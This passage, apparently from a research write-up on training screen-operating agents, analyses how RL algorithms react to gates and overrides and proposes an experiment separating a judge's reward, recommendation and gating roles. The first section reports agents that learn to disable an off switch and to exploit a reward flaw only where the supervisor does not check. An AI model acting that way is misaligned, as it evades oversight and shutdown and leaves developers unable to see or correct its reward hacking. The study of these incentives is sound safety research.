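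One test environment has a supervisor that can be fooled. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and can complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. In the simulation, honest work earns 0 and the exploit earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy uses the exploit there, the supervisor ends the run with a reward of −3. In two other environments, the agent can disable an off switch, or drink whisky that makes its later actions partly random:

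| Algorithm | What the agent learned to do | Reward for its chosen task | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries the exploit, is stopped | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The same | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and uses the exploit | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality and uses the exploit only there | 3 | Yes | No |

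Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa act as if there were no gate, so they earn less reward. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that ignoring such an override is usually suboptimal for the agent. Ignoring the gate may still suit the developer, because the agent then has no incentive to get around it and its attempts to exploit the reward remain visible. But the two algorithms also ignore the effects of the whisky. An algorithm that leaves the off switch alone because it ignores overrides will also fail to protect the agent from damage that changes its later actions.

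The result also depends on which action the program records. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the program recorded the agent's proposed action instead of the random one that replaced it. The random replacement would then count as part of the environment's response.

In the alarm example, credit matters just as much. The screen reads 7:30, the agent proposes "OK", and the gate intervenes:

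| Who gets the credit | Gate sets the minutes to 00 instead | Gate withholds the tap, with a small penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The proposed action | The agent learns that proposing "OK" works | The agent learns to avoid "OK" |
| The action that took effect | The agent learns to set the minutes | The agent learns nothing about "OK" and may keep proposing it |

If an agent learns that proposing "OK" works, it will depend on the gate and will save the wrong time once the developer removes the gate. With GRPO, a gate that corrects the mistake in every attempt can also stop the agent from learning at all, because all the attempts then earn the same reward.

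Langlois and Everitt didn't test PPO or GRPO, the methods used to train most current screen agents. These methods normally credit the action the agent proposed and increase the total reward received, so they should respond to a gate more like evolution strategies than like Q-learning. They would probably need a separate cloning loss to credit a substitute action, like the one SAGE uses for a VLM's advice. The convergence proof for Q-learning also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which it can't do if a gate always blocks some action.

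A developer could penalise the agent whenever the gate blocks one of its actions, as in the right-hand column of the table. The gate's verdict then also serves as a reward, so the judge holds two roles even if the developer meant it to hold only one.

### An experiment with eight conditions

To separate the effects of the three roles, a developer could switch each one on or off, which gives eight conditions. Every agent would start from the same policy and train for the same number of steps, with an outcome reward from a fixed check. *GUI-Shepherd* provides rough figures for two of the conditions:

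| Reward from the judge | Recommendations | Gate | Closest result in *GUI-Shepherd* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off | Off | Off | 37.0% |
| On | Off | Off | 40.5%, but without an outcome reward |
| Off | On | Off | – |
| Off | Off | On | – (37.9% with re-ranking, but no further training) |
| On | On | Off | – |
| On | Off | On | – |
| Off | On | On | – |
| On | On | On | – |

The most useful number would be the interaction between roles. With $y$ for the success rate in each condition, the interaction between reward and gate is

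$$I = (y_{\text{reward+gate}} - y_{\text{reward}}) - (y_{\text{gate}} - y_{\text{neither}})$$

If the gate adds 5 points for an agent trained without the judge's reward and 2 points for one trained with it, $I$ is −3, which means the roles overlap. The developer can calculate $I$ with recommendations off and with them on, then average the two values.

A fixed check would have to measure success, since the judge would overlook its own mistakes. The developer would test each agent with and without its recommendations and gate. People would also label a sample of proposed actions before and after training, to show whether the judge misses a larger share of bad actions afterward.

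The eight conditions alone can't show whether shared errors cause an overlap, because two good judges could also make each other partly redundant. Testing this would require repeating the four conditions that have more than one role, with a separate, equally accurate judge for each role. If success is higher with separate judges, shared errors are the likely reason.

The experiment would need many attempts at each task. With a success rate of about 40% and one attempt at each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks per condition, the averaged interaction would have a standard error of about 6 points, which is far too large to detect an overlap of 3 points. Reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 18 attempts at every task in every condition, and differences between training runs would add further uncertainty.

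*GUI-Shepherd*, *Beyond Prediction* and *LAGEA* didn't run this experiment. HiViG's tests come closest for the recommendation and action-check roles, because they measured how much its progress summaries and its action checks each contributed. But those tests kept the agents' weights fixed, so they didn't cover the reward role.
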